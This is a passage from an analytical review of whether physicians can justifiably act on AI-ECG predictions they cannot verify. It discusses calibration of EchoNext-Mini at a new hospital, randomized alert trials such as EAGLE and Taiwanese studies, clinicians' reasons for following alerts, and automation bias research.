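Who is right matters little for the decision about the knee patient, because her alert has an 11% chance of being correct on either view. The dispute matters more for the relationship between doctors and patients. Hatherley expects that physicians will have to defer to AI if it becomes more accurate than they are, and that patients will then depend on something that has no duties to them. But he deliberately leaves aside trust in institutions, which already plays a large part in medicine. When a physician acts on a blood test, she relies on the analyser and trusts the laboratory staff to maintain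 it. The staff have duties to the patient and can be held to account. If a hospital gives somebody the same duties for an ECG network, physicians can trust that person in Hatherley's full sense while only relying on the software.

### The argument against acting on these outputs

The argument against use is that a physician should let an output guide care only if she can check it or understand how it was produced. Alerts for hidden atrial fibrillation seem to allow neither, because she cannot see the arrhythmia on the tracing or follow the network's calculations, and a monitor that records no episode does not rule out the arrhythmia. The argument is weaker for low ejection fraction, because a prompt echocardiogram can check an alert, but it still applies to negative outputs, because physicians rarely send those patients for a scan.

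The rule helps physicians catch each other's mistakes. If a cardiologist says she suspects a weak ventricle because the QRS complex is wide, a colleague can point out that the patient's pacemaker widened it. If she has only an AI prediction given without a reason, the colleague has no reasoning to correct. Physicians also have to explain their decisions to patients, and telling a patient only that the computer flagged them explains little.

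Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reject the demand for understanding. Developers usually try to meet it with a second program describing how the first reached its result, for example by listing the features that mattered most. Durán and Jongsma point out that this second program is also too complex for anyone to follow in full. It might leave out variables that mattered or group cases misleadingly, and the user has no independent reason to trust its description. Their objection doesn't apply to a model small enough to work through by hand, such as the five-measurement model from Stanford, but that model was less accurate than the deep network on Stanford's own patients.

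One proposed justification for trusting a prediction that physicians cannot check is reliability. If a process usually gives correct results, a person has good reason to believe its next result without knowing how the process works. People rely on their own memory in this way, and few could explain how it works.

This reply needs a correction for screening alerts. An alert that is right 11% of the time gives a physician good reason to believe that the patient's chance of having a low ejection fraction has risen from 2% to 11%, but not that the patient has one. A track record can therefore justify acting on an output that is probably false, as long as the physician knows roughly how probable it is.

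Durán and Jongsma also hold that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A network might correctly detect a weak ventricle in a 91-year-old man who has decided against further treatment. The physician would be right to believe the output and right not to act on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that their critics' most prominent worry was whether reliability can replace transparency.

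### The comparison with laboratory tests

Physicians already act on results they cannot check by looking. Troponin, a protein in heart muscle cells, leaks into the blood when the cells are damaged. In a patient with chest pain, a raised troponin level can lead to hospital admission and an urgent examination of the coronary arteries. The physician cannot see troponin in a tube of blood, and few could describe the chemistry of the test in detail.

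*Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026) reports interviews with twelve physicians in Stockholm. One doubted that full transparency was necessary. Another said that an AI output "must function like a laboratory result". It should arrive in the physician's inbox and count only after the physician has weighed it against the other clinical information and signed it.

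Medicine also uses treatments that nobody fully understands. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before researchers knew how it worked, and they still do not know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Researchers had good theoretical reasons to expect that beta-carotene and vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large American trial early because participants who took the supplements developed more lung cancer than those who did not. If a known mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a treatment, it seems arbitrary to demand one for an ECG network's predictions.

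The comparison instead fails because a troponin test works through known steps. The patient's blood mixes with antibodies, proteins that bind to troponin, and a second antibody carries a label that gives off a signal, often light. The analyser measures the signal and converts it to a concentration using a curve made from samples of known strength. The physician doesn't need to know these steps, but someone else knows them and can work out what might go wrong. For example, high doses of the vitamin biotin can distort some troponin tests because those tests use biotin to hold the antibodies in place.

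Laboratories also run control samples of known concentration and hold back patients' results when the controls come out wrong. If a spoiled batch of reagent makes a control read 20 instead of 40, the staff find the fault that morning without knowing anything about the patients.

Hospitals have no good daily check for an ECG network. A hospital could run the same hundred stored ECGs through the network every morning, but the outputs would change only if someone had changed the software. This test would not detect that the hospital had bought ECG machines with different filters, or that a new clinic was sending in much younger patients. To detect such changes, the hospital would have to compare recent outputs with recent echocardiograms, which takes months and misses patients who don't get an echocardiogram.

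Some failures are obvious to the physician. When Anumana's device rejects a recording, for example, the physician gets no result to rely on. But the Stanford network continued to produce scores, without any such warning, when it lost much of its accuracy on the UK Biobank volunteers.

The laboratory comparison therefore shows that physicians may sometimes act on results they cannot check or understand, but not that they may act on ECG networks now. Physicians can rely on troponin because it has a track record in many hospitals and daily checks for faults, so whether they can rely on an ECG network depends on how good its record is.

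### EchoNext-Mini at a new hospital

EchoNext-Mini, the small public version of EchoNext, is a good test case because anyone can download it. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (September 2026) reports an independent test in which researchers applied the network, unchanged, to the ECGs of 45,878 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had an echocardiogram within a year of the ECG, and half had one within two days. The researchers also ran the network on the test data that its developers at Columbia had released with it and reproduced the published accuracy almost exactly. Differences in Boston therefore did not come from a mistake in running the software.

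The table shows five of the network's twelve outputs. Aortic stenosis is a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the left ventricle, and a pericardial effusion is fluid around the heart.

| Output | AUC, Columbia | AUC, Boston | Average probability given, Boston | Patients with the condition, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction (≤45%) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 40% | 16% |
| Thickened left ventricular wall | 0.73 | 0.68 | 42% | 22% |
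| Aortic stenosis | 0.86 | 0.78 | 40% | 5% |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 39% | 0.6% |
| Any structural heart disease | 0.82 | 0.79 | 44% | 47% |

The network's AUC held up fairly well in Boston, where it put patients in nearly the right order of risk, though the loss was larger for aortic stenosis. A model is calibrated if about 40% of the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of a condition have that condition. The network's combined output was close to calibrated, but its probabilities for all eleven separate conditions were far too high. Giving every patient the hospital's average rate for the condition would have scored better on all eleven, by a standard measure of how far probabilities are from actual outcomes.

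The AUC cannot reveal this fault, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The network already overestimated risk on the Columbia test data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the error. Its average predicted probability of a low ejection fraction was 35%, but 18% of those ECGs came from patients who had one. The researchers traced the error to the network's final layer, where the baseline values for all conditions were almost the same, although some conditions were more than sixty times as common as others in the training data. The network's outputs for single conditions therefore barely reflect how rare each condition is.

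Anyone with the developers' training figures can largely correct this by multiplying the network's odds by the odds of the condition in the training data. Suppose the network's output for a low ejection fraction is 40%, and 18% of the training ECGs came from patients with the condition. The network's odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, and the training odds are 0.18/0.82, or 0.22. Their product is 0.15, or a probability of about 13%. By the rule from the knee patient's case, a physician who believed the 40% would act if the benefit was at least 1.5 times the harm, while one who knew the chance was 13% would require a benefit nearly seven times the harm.

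In Boston, this correction still left the average probability of a low ejection fraction about six percentage points too high. Adjusting the outputs to local echocardiogram results removed the remaining error, but a hospital needs its own echocardiograms to do this.

A hospital can still use the uncorrected scores to decide who gets an echocardiogram first, because that requires only the order of the scores. If the Boston hospital had scanned only the tenth of patients with the highest combined scores, 90% of the scans would have shown structural heart disease. Those scans would have found 19% of all cases, compared with 10% from scanning a random tenth. The real gain would be smaller, because physicians already give urgent patients priority. Physicians had also referred all of these patients for a scan, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the scores would screen healthy people.

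The record also has weaknesses that an overall AUC does not show. The combined AUC fell from 0.77 in patients under 65 to 0.73 in those aged 80 and over. For aortic regurgitation, a leak in the same valve, most of the Boston reports had no grade, and the researchers followed the developers in counting a missing grade as no disease. The AUC was 0.73 with that method and 0.63 when they included only graded reports. They regard the two figures as bounds because the methods introduce errors in opposite directions.

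An ECG network can have a good record of ranking patients by risk but a poor record for the probabilities it reports. A physician who hears that the network "was validated" needs to know which of the two was tested. Outsiders cannot run this kind of test on most published networks, because few developers release their models.

### A trial of mortality alerts

A network can also have a track record of helping patients, which a study of accuracy cannot provide. A randomized trial by Lin and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) tested ECG alerts for a high risk of death with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan. In the intervention group, physicians received the network's report and a warning message about any patient with a high-risk ECG. In the control group, they received neither.

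Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group and 4.3% in the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). If the difference is real, the alerts prevented about one death for every 140 patients. Most of the reduction occurred among patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69), who received more intensive care if their physicians had seen the alert.

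Physicians in the trial could not check individual alerts, because a high risk of dying is not visible on the tracing and no examination can confirm it. The patient's outcome does not show whether the alert was correct either. If a flagged patient goes to intensive care and survives, the alert may have saved him or may have been a false alarm, and the better the physicians respond, the more often a correct alert will look like a mistake. Only a comparison between the trial's groups can show whether the alerts helped.

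The trial is the strongest counterexample to the rule that physicians should act only on what they can check or understand. On its evidence, a physician in that hospital who ignored the alerts because she could not verify them would have had slightly more patients die.

The evidence is not overwhelming, though, because the upper end of the confidence interval is 0.99, so the true effect could be close to zero. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the intervention group and 2.4% of the control group died of heart disease, a hazard ratio of 0.07. That effect is larger than one would expect from a warning message, and its very wide confidence interval (0.01 to 0.56) indicates that it is based on few deaths. Lin and colleagues write that they do not fully know how the alerts reduced mortality.

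The trial also tested the network together with the physicians and wards that responded to it, so a hospital with no free intensive care beds could install the same software and see no benefit. A trial of mortality alerts provides no evidence about alerts for hidden atrial fibrillation.

### What physicians say they want

Two research groups asked physicians about this in the winter and spring of 2023–24. Allgårdh and colleagues spoke to 12 physicians in the Stockholm region, four of them cardiologists, who had read ECGs for a median of ten years. All routinely saw the output of rule-based software, but none had used a deep-learning ECG model in practice, so they were describing their expectations.

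The Stockholm physicians disagreed about how much explanation they needed. One said that when the stakes are high, physicians need to know which part of the ECG the algorithm used, and another compared opaque algorithms to "oracles". A third wanted more solid evidence than an AI's suggestion before accepting a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, but thought an answer alone might be enough for other things, as with CRP, a blood marker of inflammation. Several would trust an algorithm only if it had been validated, and one would wait until "everyone seems to agree that the technology is sound".

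In the UK, Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians from cardiology, emergency medicine, anaesthesia, critical care, general practice and junior training posts. Most did not trust existing ECG software. One called it "wildly inaccurate", and others had learned early in training to ignore it. Yet they were optimistic about future AI, and the majority did not particularly want to understand how it reached a result if it was highly accurate. An emergency physician said that in practice "I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much information.

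That preference fits the idea that a track record can be enough. But the interviewers showed the clinicians ECGs in which warmer colours marked a long QT interval, which a clinician can find and measure on the tracing. Their answers may not carry over to a prediction that they cannot check, such as hidden atrial fibrillation. They also answered on the assumption that the software would be accurate, which a physician has to find out in practice.

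Both samples are small and not random. Eight of the Stockholm participants were referred by the first four, and the UK participants were volunteers who answered invitations and received a £50 voucher. The interviews show which views exist among physicians, but not how common they are. They suggest that physicians' opinions of the old software will carry over to the new. Lee and See describe this effect more generally, saying that people's trust in a machine they have not yet used depends on their experience with similar machines and on what colleagues say.

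### Why personal experience is a poor guide

Physicians who use a network will judge it by their own patients, which works badly for rare conditions. If 11% of alerts are right, the chance that a physician's first three alerts are all wrong is 0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89, or 70%, and the chance that the first ten are all wrong is 31%. A physician would need 26 alerts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct one.

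| Alerts followed up | Chance that all are wrong, if 11% of alerts are right | Chance that all are wrong, if the network is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 94% |
| 10 | 31% | 82% |
| 26 | 5% | 59% |

The last column assumes a network that flags patients at random in a group where 2% have the condition. If a physician starts out thinking the network is equally likely to be useful or useless, she should put the chance that it is useless at 57% after three false alarms in a row and at 72% after ten. Most people would probably have given up on it well before the tenth, and three times in ten the network they gave up on would be one that works exactly as its developers claimed.

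Early luck can also make a physician trust the alerts too much. If she finds a weak heart among her first three alerts, her personal success rate is at least 33%, three times the true rate of 11%, and she may order treatment that an 11% chance does not justify.

Physicians learn even less about the network's accuracy from its negative outputs. When a condition is rare, nearly all of these outputs would be correct even if the network produced them at random, and physicians rarely scan those patients.

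These figures also assume that the physician learns how each alert turned out. In the two trials that Bollmann and colleagues describe, about half of the flagged patients had no further examination, so a physician would need about 50 alerts to learn 26 outcomes. For hidden atrial fibrillation, she would learn less from each patient. In the trial by Noseworthy and colleagues, monitors found an episode in 7.6% of the high-risk patients. At that rate, ten flagged patients in a row would have no episode recorded 45% of the time, and some of them could still have the condition.

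A hospital can measure how often its own alerts are right by pooling results across physicians, which no single physician can do. If 11% of alerts are right and the hospital follows up 400 of them, the measured share will usually lie between 8% and 14%. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful network from a useless one, and to notice if the share drops after a change of ECG machines. Echocardiograms in a smaller, random sample of patients with negative outputs would show roughly how many cases the network misses. These checks would be the closest equivalent to a laboratory's control samples. They would work for low ejection fraction and, with long enough monitoring, partly for hidden atrial fibrillation. They would not work for ECG age read as biological age, because the hospital would have no results to pool.

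## How clinicians acted on low-ejection-fraction alerts

The physicians interviewed in Stockholm and Britain mostly described what they expected to do with a deep-learning ECG model. Randomized trials have recorded what clinicians did after a low-ejection-fraction alert. These clinicians could not check the alert on the tracing, but they could order an echocardiogram, ask a cardiologist or do nothing.

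### The EAGLE trial

EAGLE (ECG AI-Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction), published in 2021, was the first randomized trial to compare an ECG network with usual care. The Mayo Clinic, which holds a patent on the network, ran the trial at its primary care practices in Minnesota and Wisconsin. The trial included 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG for ordinary clinical reasons between August 2019 and March 2020. The network analysed every ECG, and researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see its results or to work as usual.

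*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the report that clinicians received, which suggested ordering an echocardiogram if the result was positive and called for no action if it was negative. Clinicians also got an email after a positive result, and reminders followed if they neither ordered the echocardiogram nor gave a reason for declining. The reminders were weekly, according to *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*.

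Clinicians who saw the AI results diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% in usual care, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. Sau and Ng give an odds ratio of 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61), so the true gain could be close to zero. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers of scans behind this result.

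| | Clinicians saw the output | Clinicians did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the network flagged | 692 of 11,573 | 664 of 11,068 |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Unflagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |
| All patients who had an echocardiogram | 19.2% | 18.2% |

Out of every 100 flagged patients, about 38 would have had an echocardiogram anyway, about 12 more had one because of the alert, and 50 had none. The alert made a bigger difference among outpatients, raising the share of flagged patients who had an echocardiogram from 30.5% to 49.2%. The total number of echocardiograms hardly changed, because the network flagged only 6% of patients.

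The alerts added scans without making clinicians worse at choosing whom to scan. About 22% of the scans of flagged patients showed an ejection fraction of 40% or less, whether or not the clinician had seen the alert. If clinicians in usual care had been good at identifying which flagged patients had weak hearts, the extra scans should have found a low ejection fraction less often, because they went to patients whom clinicians would not otherwise have scanned.

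In the trial, 22% of the flagged patients who were scanned had weak hearts. If the rate was half that among the 349 flagged patients who had no scan, clinicians missed about 38 cases. Thao and colleagues assume a much higher rate, 34%, in the model they used to estimate that the alerts cost $27,858 for each additional year of healthy life. They took the 34% from the network's earlier accuracy studies. Because it is higher than the trial's 22%, the model may overstate the harm of ignoring an alert.

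Clinicians did not use negative results to avoid scans either, since they scanned about 17% of unflagged patients in both groups. In the alert group, 24 of the 102 patients found to have an ejection fraction of 40% or less had a negative result from the network, so clinicians would have missed nearly a quarter of these cases if they had skipped the scan after a negative result.

Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients diagnosed with a low ejection fraction by echocardiogram received at least one prescription for it.

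### Who followed the alerts

In *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* (2022), Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues studied only the 165 clinicians in the alert group. They classed 41 as high adopters and 124 as low adopters, based on how often each ordered an echocardiogram after an alert. Cardiovascular Business gives the cutoff as 64.3% of alerts. High adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, and low adopters in 16.9%.

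In DAIC's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* (2022), David Rushlow, who led the analysis, said his group had not expected the diagnosis rate to double. But diagnosing a low ejection fraction requires a scan, so clinicians who order more scans per alert will normally diagnose more cases. If scans found a weak heart equally often in both groups, ordering about twice as many per flagged patient would be enough to explain the difference. The result shows that following alerts finds more disease, as the randomized comparison had already shown, but it doesn't show that high adopters judged the alerts better.

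The classification is also unreliable, because the 165 clinicians received only 692 alerts, about four each. If every clinician had received exactly four alerts and decided each one by tossing a coin, about 31% would have ordered at least three scans and so counted as high adopters, more than the 25% in the trial. Some clinicians may therefore have been high adopters only by chance.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways. High adopters were more often nurse practitioners or physician assistants than physicians, worked more often in family medicine than in internal medicine, and tended to have less complex patients. Age, sex, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference. Rushlow described the high adopters as less experienced with complex patients, so they may have followed alerts because they were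 less sure of themselves. But clinicians whose patients have several serious illnesses also have more good reasons to turn down an alert. The adoption analysis cannot separate these explanations because it recorded clinicians' orders but not their reasons.

### What clinicians used in place of a check

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, asked clinicians why they had or had not followed the alerts. They chose the five EAGLE teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least often, and spoke to 29 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in seven focus groups and five individual interviews. Neither the interviewers nor the clinicians knew which group a team belonged to. All the clinicians had received at least one positive result and could correctly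 describe what the tool did.

Barry and colleagues report that clinicians compared alerts with what they knew about the patient. None of the reported reasons for doubting an alert came from the tracing. One clinician had received three alerts, all about patients the clinician knew very well. One of these patients had end-stage liver failure, and the clinician recalled, "I knew that immediately that that wasn't gonna be valid". The clinician then partly took this back, wondering whether the alert was invalid or just incorrect.

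Severe liver disease is a much better reason to doubt that an echocardiogram would help than to think that the ejection fraction is normal. It does not protect the heart, but a patient dying of liver failure may gain nothing from a new heart diagnosis. Other clinicians made the same point about patients in cancer treatment.

One clinician who received alerts about patients with known heart disease thought the alerts made no sense. "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding," this clinician said. Yet a patient who has had a heart attack is more likely than others to have a weak ventricle, so known heart disease makes an alert more believable. It can also make the alert less useful, if a cardiologist is already treating the patient or a recent scan has already shown whether the ventricle is weak. EAGLE left out patients with diagnosed heart failure but not those with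 other heart conditions, and clinicians complained that they had no guidance on when to repeat an earlier echocardiogram.

This clinician changed course after about two cases, which would be too few to judge the network even if both echocardiograms had come back normal. The alerts had seemed pointless rather than wrong. A clinician who starts ignoring alerts for that reason will also ignore one that might be the first warning of heart disease in a patient not known to have it.

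One clinician was glad of the notification and admitted they would have missed the diagnosis without it. Another wanted to touch the patient and listen to the heart, and did not care if "something just got triggered". A physical examination can reveal swollen legs or fluid in the lungs, but a patient with a low ejection fraction may have neither, and the trial was designed to find those patients. Other clinicians worried that the network had been trained on patients unlike theirs.

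Many of the reasons for not acting had nothing to do with whether the alert was right:

- Results went to the patient's primary care clinician even when someone else had ordered the ECG, for instance in an emergency department, and the clinician did not know who was responsible.
- The emails arrived outside appointments and had no link to the patient's record. One clinician said that calling a patient about an alert took an extra half hour.
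- Clinicians rarely opened the full report in the record, and several could not remember where to find it.
- An echocardiogram could cost several thousand dollars, and extra scans might delay patients who needed one more urgently.
- Some found it hard to tell a patient that they might have heart failure "because a computer said so".

Barry and colleagues found no prominent differences in concerns between the teams that followed the advice most and those that followed it least. Clinicians with the same complaints apparently acted differently, so what they say about an alert is a weak guide to what they will do. The clinicians interviewed were recalling decisions from earlier months, and 29 people from one health system cannot represent all of primary care.

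### Hospital patients in Taiwan

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested alerts on patients at one academic hospital in Taiwan whose physicians were not cardiologists. The physicians had all agreed to take part. The researchers divided 13,631 patients into two groups by medical record number, so the same physician could receive alerts about some patients and not others. When the network flagged an ECG in the alert group, a warning appeared on the physician's screen.

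Physicians found an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 30 days in 1.5% of patients in the alert group and 1.1% in the control group (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). As in EAGLE, the two groups received echocardiograms at almost the same rate (17.1% and 17.3%). Unlike in EAGLE, the alerts in Taiwan did not increase scans among the patients the network flagged.

| Flagged patients | Physicians saw the alert | Physicians did not see it |
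|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Saw a cardiologist | 184 (29.3%) | 137 (23.5%) |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (36.7%) | 248 (42.5%) |
| Had neither | 310 (49.3%) | 266 (45.6%) |
| Low ejection fraction found by echocardiogram | 79 | 50 |
| Share of echocardiograms that found one | 34.2% | 20.2% |

Physicians who saw the alerts found more weak hearts with fewer scans than physicians who did not. Tsai and colleagues think this is because cardiologists directed scans to the right patients. They base this on an analysis of consultations that they added after seeing the results, and they say it can only suggest an explanation.

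Their figures only partly support this. Of the 29 additional diagnoses in the alert group, 19 were in patients who had seen a cardiologist and 10 in patients who had not. Among those who had not, physicians with the alert ordered scans for fewer patients than physicians without it (30.3% against 40.4%) but found more low ejection fractions (43 against 33). Tsai and colleagues suggest that physicians trusted the output and became more selective. But every patient in this comparison was flagged, so the warning gave physicians no reason to scan one and not another. Physicians with the alert may have examined patients more closely before deciding, or used the network's numerical estimate of the ejection fraction if the report showed it. Chance may also account for some of the difference.

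The additional diagnoses were all of mild or moderate weakness. Among flagged patients, physicians found 64 with an ejection fraction of 31% to 50% when they saw the alert and 33 when they did not. For an ejection fraction of 30% or less, they found 15 with the alert and 17 without it. Physicians may find the most severe cases without help because those patients are more likely to be visibly ill.

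The researchers first registered a trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less within 90 days. They later raised the limit to 50%, shortened the period to 30 days and cut the trial to one hospital, but did not update the registry until October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. They disclose these changes and say that milder heart weakness is clinically relevant in hospital patients. The higher limit still affects how much weight to give the trial's result, because it includes the range in which the alerts made a difference. The trial gives little sign that the alerts helped to find the most severe cases. Deaths within 30 days were about equal in the two groups, at 4.3% and 4.5%.

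### Pooled results and a trial that stopped early

*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined results from EAGLE, the Taiwanese trial and a Nigerian trial in pregnant women and new mothers. Across the three, clinicians were 1.36 times as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction when the network's result was available (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64). The Nigerian trial does not show how clinicians respond to alerts, because every woman in its AI group had an echocardiogram under the protocol. The paper lists the certainty of its main result as high in the text but low in the table.

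Ahmed and colleagues give EAGLE's positive predictive value as about 19.5%, which is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis. Half of the flagged patients never had a scan. Among those who did, about 39% had an ejection fraction of 50% or less. Counting every ignored alert as a false alarm therefore halves the network's apparent accuracy.

Another trial, AIM ECG-AI, was designed to test Anumana's commercial version of the Mayo network. Anumana sponsored it at Duke, UT Southwestern and three Mayo Clinic sites. It began in June 2024 and ended in May 2025 with 11,610 participants. Biotech Hunter's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software* reproduces the registry entry, which lists the trial as terminated and gives no reason. Ahmed and colleagues still counted it as ongoing and found no results when they updated their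 search in September 2026.

No public source explains why AIM ECG-AI stopped early. Money, slow recruitment and disappointing data are all possible reasons. Its unpublished data from 11,610 people could change the pooled estimate, which includes only positive trials. Clinicians in AIM ECG-AI had to open a link in the patient's record to see the AI result, and the registry entry mentions no emails, so the trial might have shown how many clinicians look for such a result when nobody reminds them.

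### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

In EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial, the network ran automatically on ECGs that patients were already having, whereas in TRICORDER clinicians had to use a new device. This British trial tested an Eko digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short single-lead ECG. The stethoscope's three algorithms screen for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and heart murmurs, which can be a sign of valve disease.

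The low-ejection-fraction algorithm uses the ECG alone. The earlier London study, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, used a twelve-lead network that researchers had retrained to work with one lead. Presumably the atrial fibrillation algorithm also uses the ECG and the murmur algorithm uses the sound recording. Low ejection fraction is the only one of the three outputs that a clinician cannot check on the spot, because the rhythm shows on the ECG and a murmur can be heard.

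The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, let clinicians decide when to use the device. The results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Triple cardiovascular disease detection*. Of 205 general practices, 96 received the stethoscopes. They detected heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the other 109 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so there was no gain in detection.

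Low use is the most likely explanation. Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, but the 96 practices had 701,933 registered patients, so fewer than 2% of patients had the test. The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged about 13 examinations each. *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk*, an account of the trial in the Dutch trade magazine ICT&health, reports that 40% of the practices had stopped using the device entirely within a year and another 40% used it little. Clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record by hand and arrange any follow-up test themselves. Mihir Kelshiker, who helped to lead the trial, said in NIHR Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* that some practices used it less over time because it added steps to routine care.

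*The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026), from the device's manufacturer, Eko Health, instead emphasizes that heart failure was detected 2.3 times as often among patients examined with the device as under standard practice. But clinicians chose whom to examine, and they were more likely to use the device when they already suspected a heart problem. Those patients would have had more diagnoses than others even without the algorithm. Only the comparison between randomly assigned practices avoids this problem.

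TRICORDER is weak evidence about whether clinicians trust outputs they cannot check. Practices with the device also did not detect more atrial fibrillation or valve disease, although clinicians have ways to check for both. The extra steps would have discouraged clinicians from using the device even if they could have checked its outputs.

### Reading trust from an echocardiogram order

Researchers can count echocardiogram orders, but clinicians may place them for different reasons. One physician may order a scan despite thinking the alert is probably false, as in the knee patient's case. Another may order it because she believes the alert, and a third may have no opinion but want the weekly emails to stop. All three count as following the advice in the trial data, though the third might have ordered the scan even if the network had picked patients at random.

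A missing order is just as ambiguous. The clinician may have doubted the network, known of a scan from last month, judged the patient's other problems more urgent, assumed the hospital would deal with it, or never read the email. In the EchoNext reader study, by contrast, cardiologists recorded a judgement on each ECG they read, so researchers could see how often they saw a correct output and still disagreed with it.

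EAGLE offers some evidence that clinicians acted on alerts out of caution rather than general trust in the network. They acted on more of the positive results than clinicians in usual care did, but scanned unflagged patients just as often. If they had trusted the network in general, they might have cancelled some scans after negative results. But only positive results triggered an email, and clinicians rarely opened the report, so many may not have known that a result was negative. They may also have ordered those scans for other reasons, such as a murmur, which a negative result would not explain.

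Repeated email reminders could explain part of the difference between EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial. Scans of flagged patients rose in EAGLE, where emails kept arriving until the clinician responded, but not in Taiwan, where Tsai and colleagues describe only an on-screen warning. Other differences between the trials could also explain the gap. Hospital physicians see their patients every day and can call a cardiologist to the ward, and physicians in the Taiwanese control group already scanned 42.5% of flagged patients, a larger share than in EAGLE's control group. Clinicians in EAGLE's focus groups found the emails irritating and confusing, so they had noticed them, but they may not have acted on them.

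A trial could separate these motives. Researchers could send reminders to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians who receive alerts, then compare orders between the halves to measure the effect of the reminders. They could also ask each clinician, before the order goes through, to estimate the probability that the patient has a low ejection fraction. For an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a well-informed answer would be around 22%, given EAGLE's results. A clinician who says 80% trusts the alert too much, even though ordering the scan is sensible. A third group could receive the same suggestion to order an echocardiogram, but for patients selected by age and medical history instead of by a network. If clinicians followed those suggestions just as often, the prompt would explain their behaviour, whatever they thought of the AI.

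## Automation bias in reading electrocardiograms with older software

Clinicians in the alert trials could reasonably order a scan even if they thought the alert was probably false. Experiments with older ECG software tested how a wrong printed statement affects a physician's reading and treatment. The term used in these experiments, automation bias, comes from research on aircraft cockpits.

### Two errors from the cockpit

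In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with automated aids in flight. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues define automation bias as the errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who makes such an error relies on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

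Skitka distinguishes two errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's advice without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A physician who overlooks a long QT interval because the printout does not mention it makes an omission error. One who prescribes anticoagulants because the printout says "atrial fibrillation" above a tracing with regular P waves makes a commission error. A physician can make both errors at once when reading an ECG, because the software always prints a statement. If it prints "normal ECG" above a tracing of a heart attack, a physician who agrees follows wrong advice and misses a problem the software did not flag.

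Both definitions assume that the person had other information and did not use it properly. Skitka relied on this assumption in an experiment with 80 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target on a simulated flight display while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were, so they should have followed the gauges and map whenever the aid disagreed with them.

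| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid seem surprisingly good at noticing the six unannounced events, partly because Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. She applied the same rule to both groups. The aid improved performance overall but still caused many errors. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

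These students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, yet they often followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be perfect. In Lee and See's terms, they relied on the aid too much even though they trusted it too little. This may be because the tracking task needed constant attention and following a message was quicker than reading a gauge.

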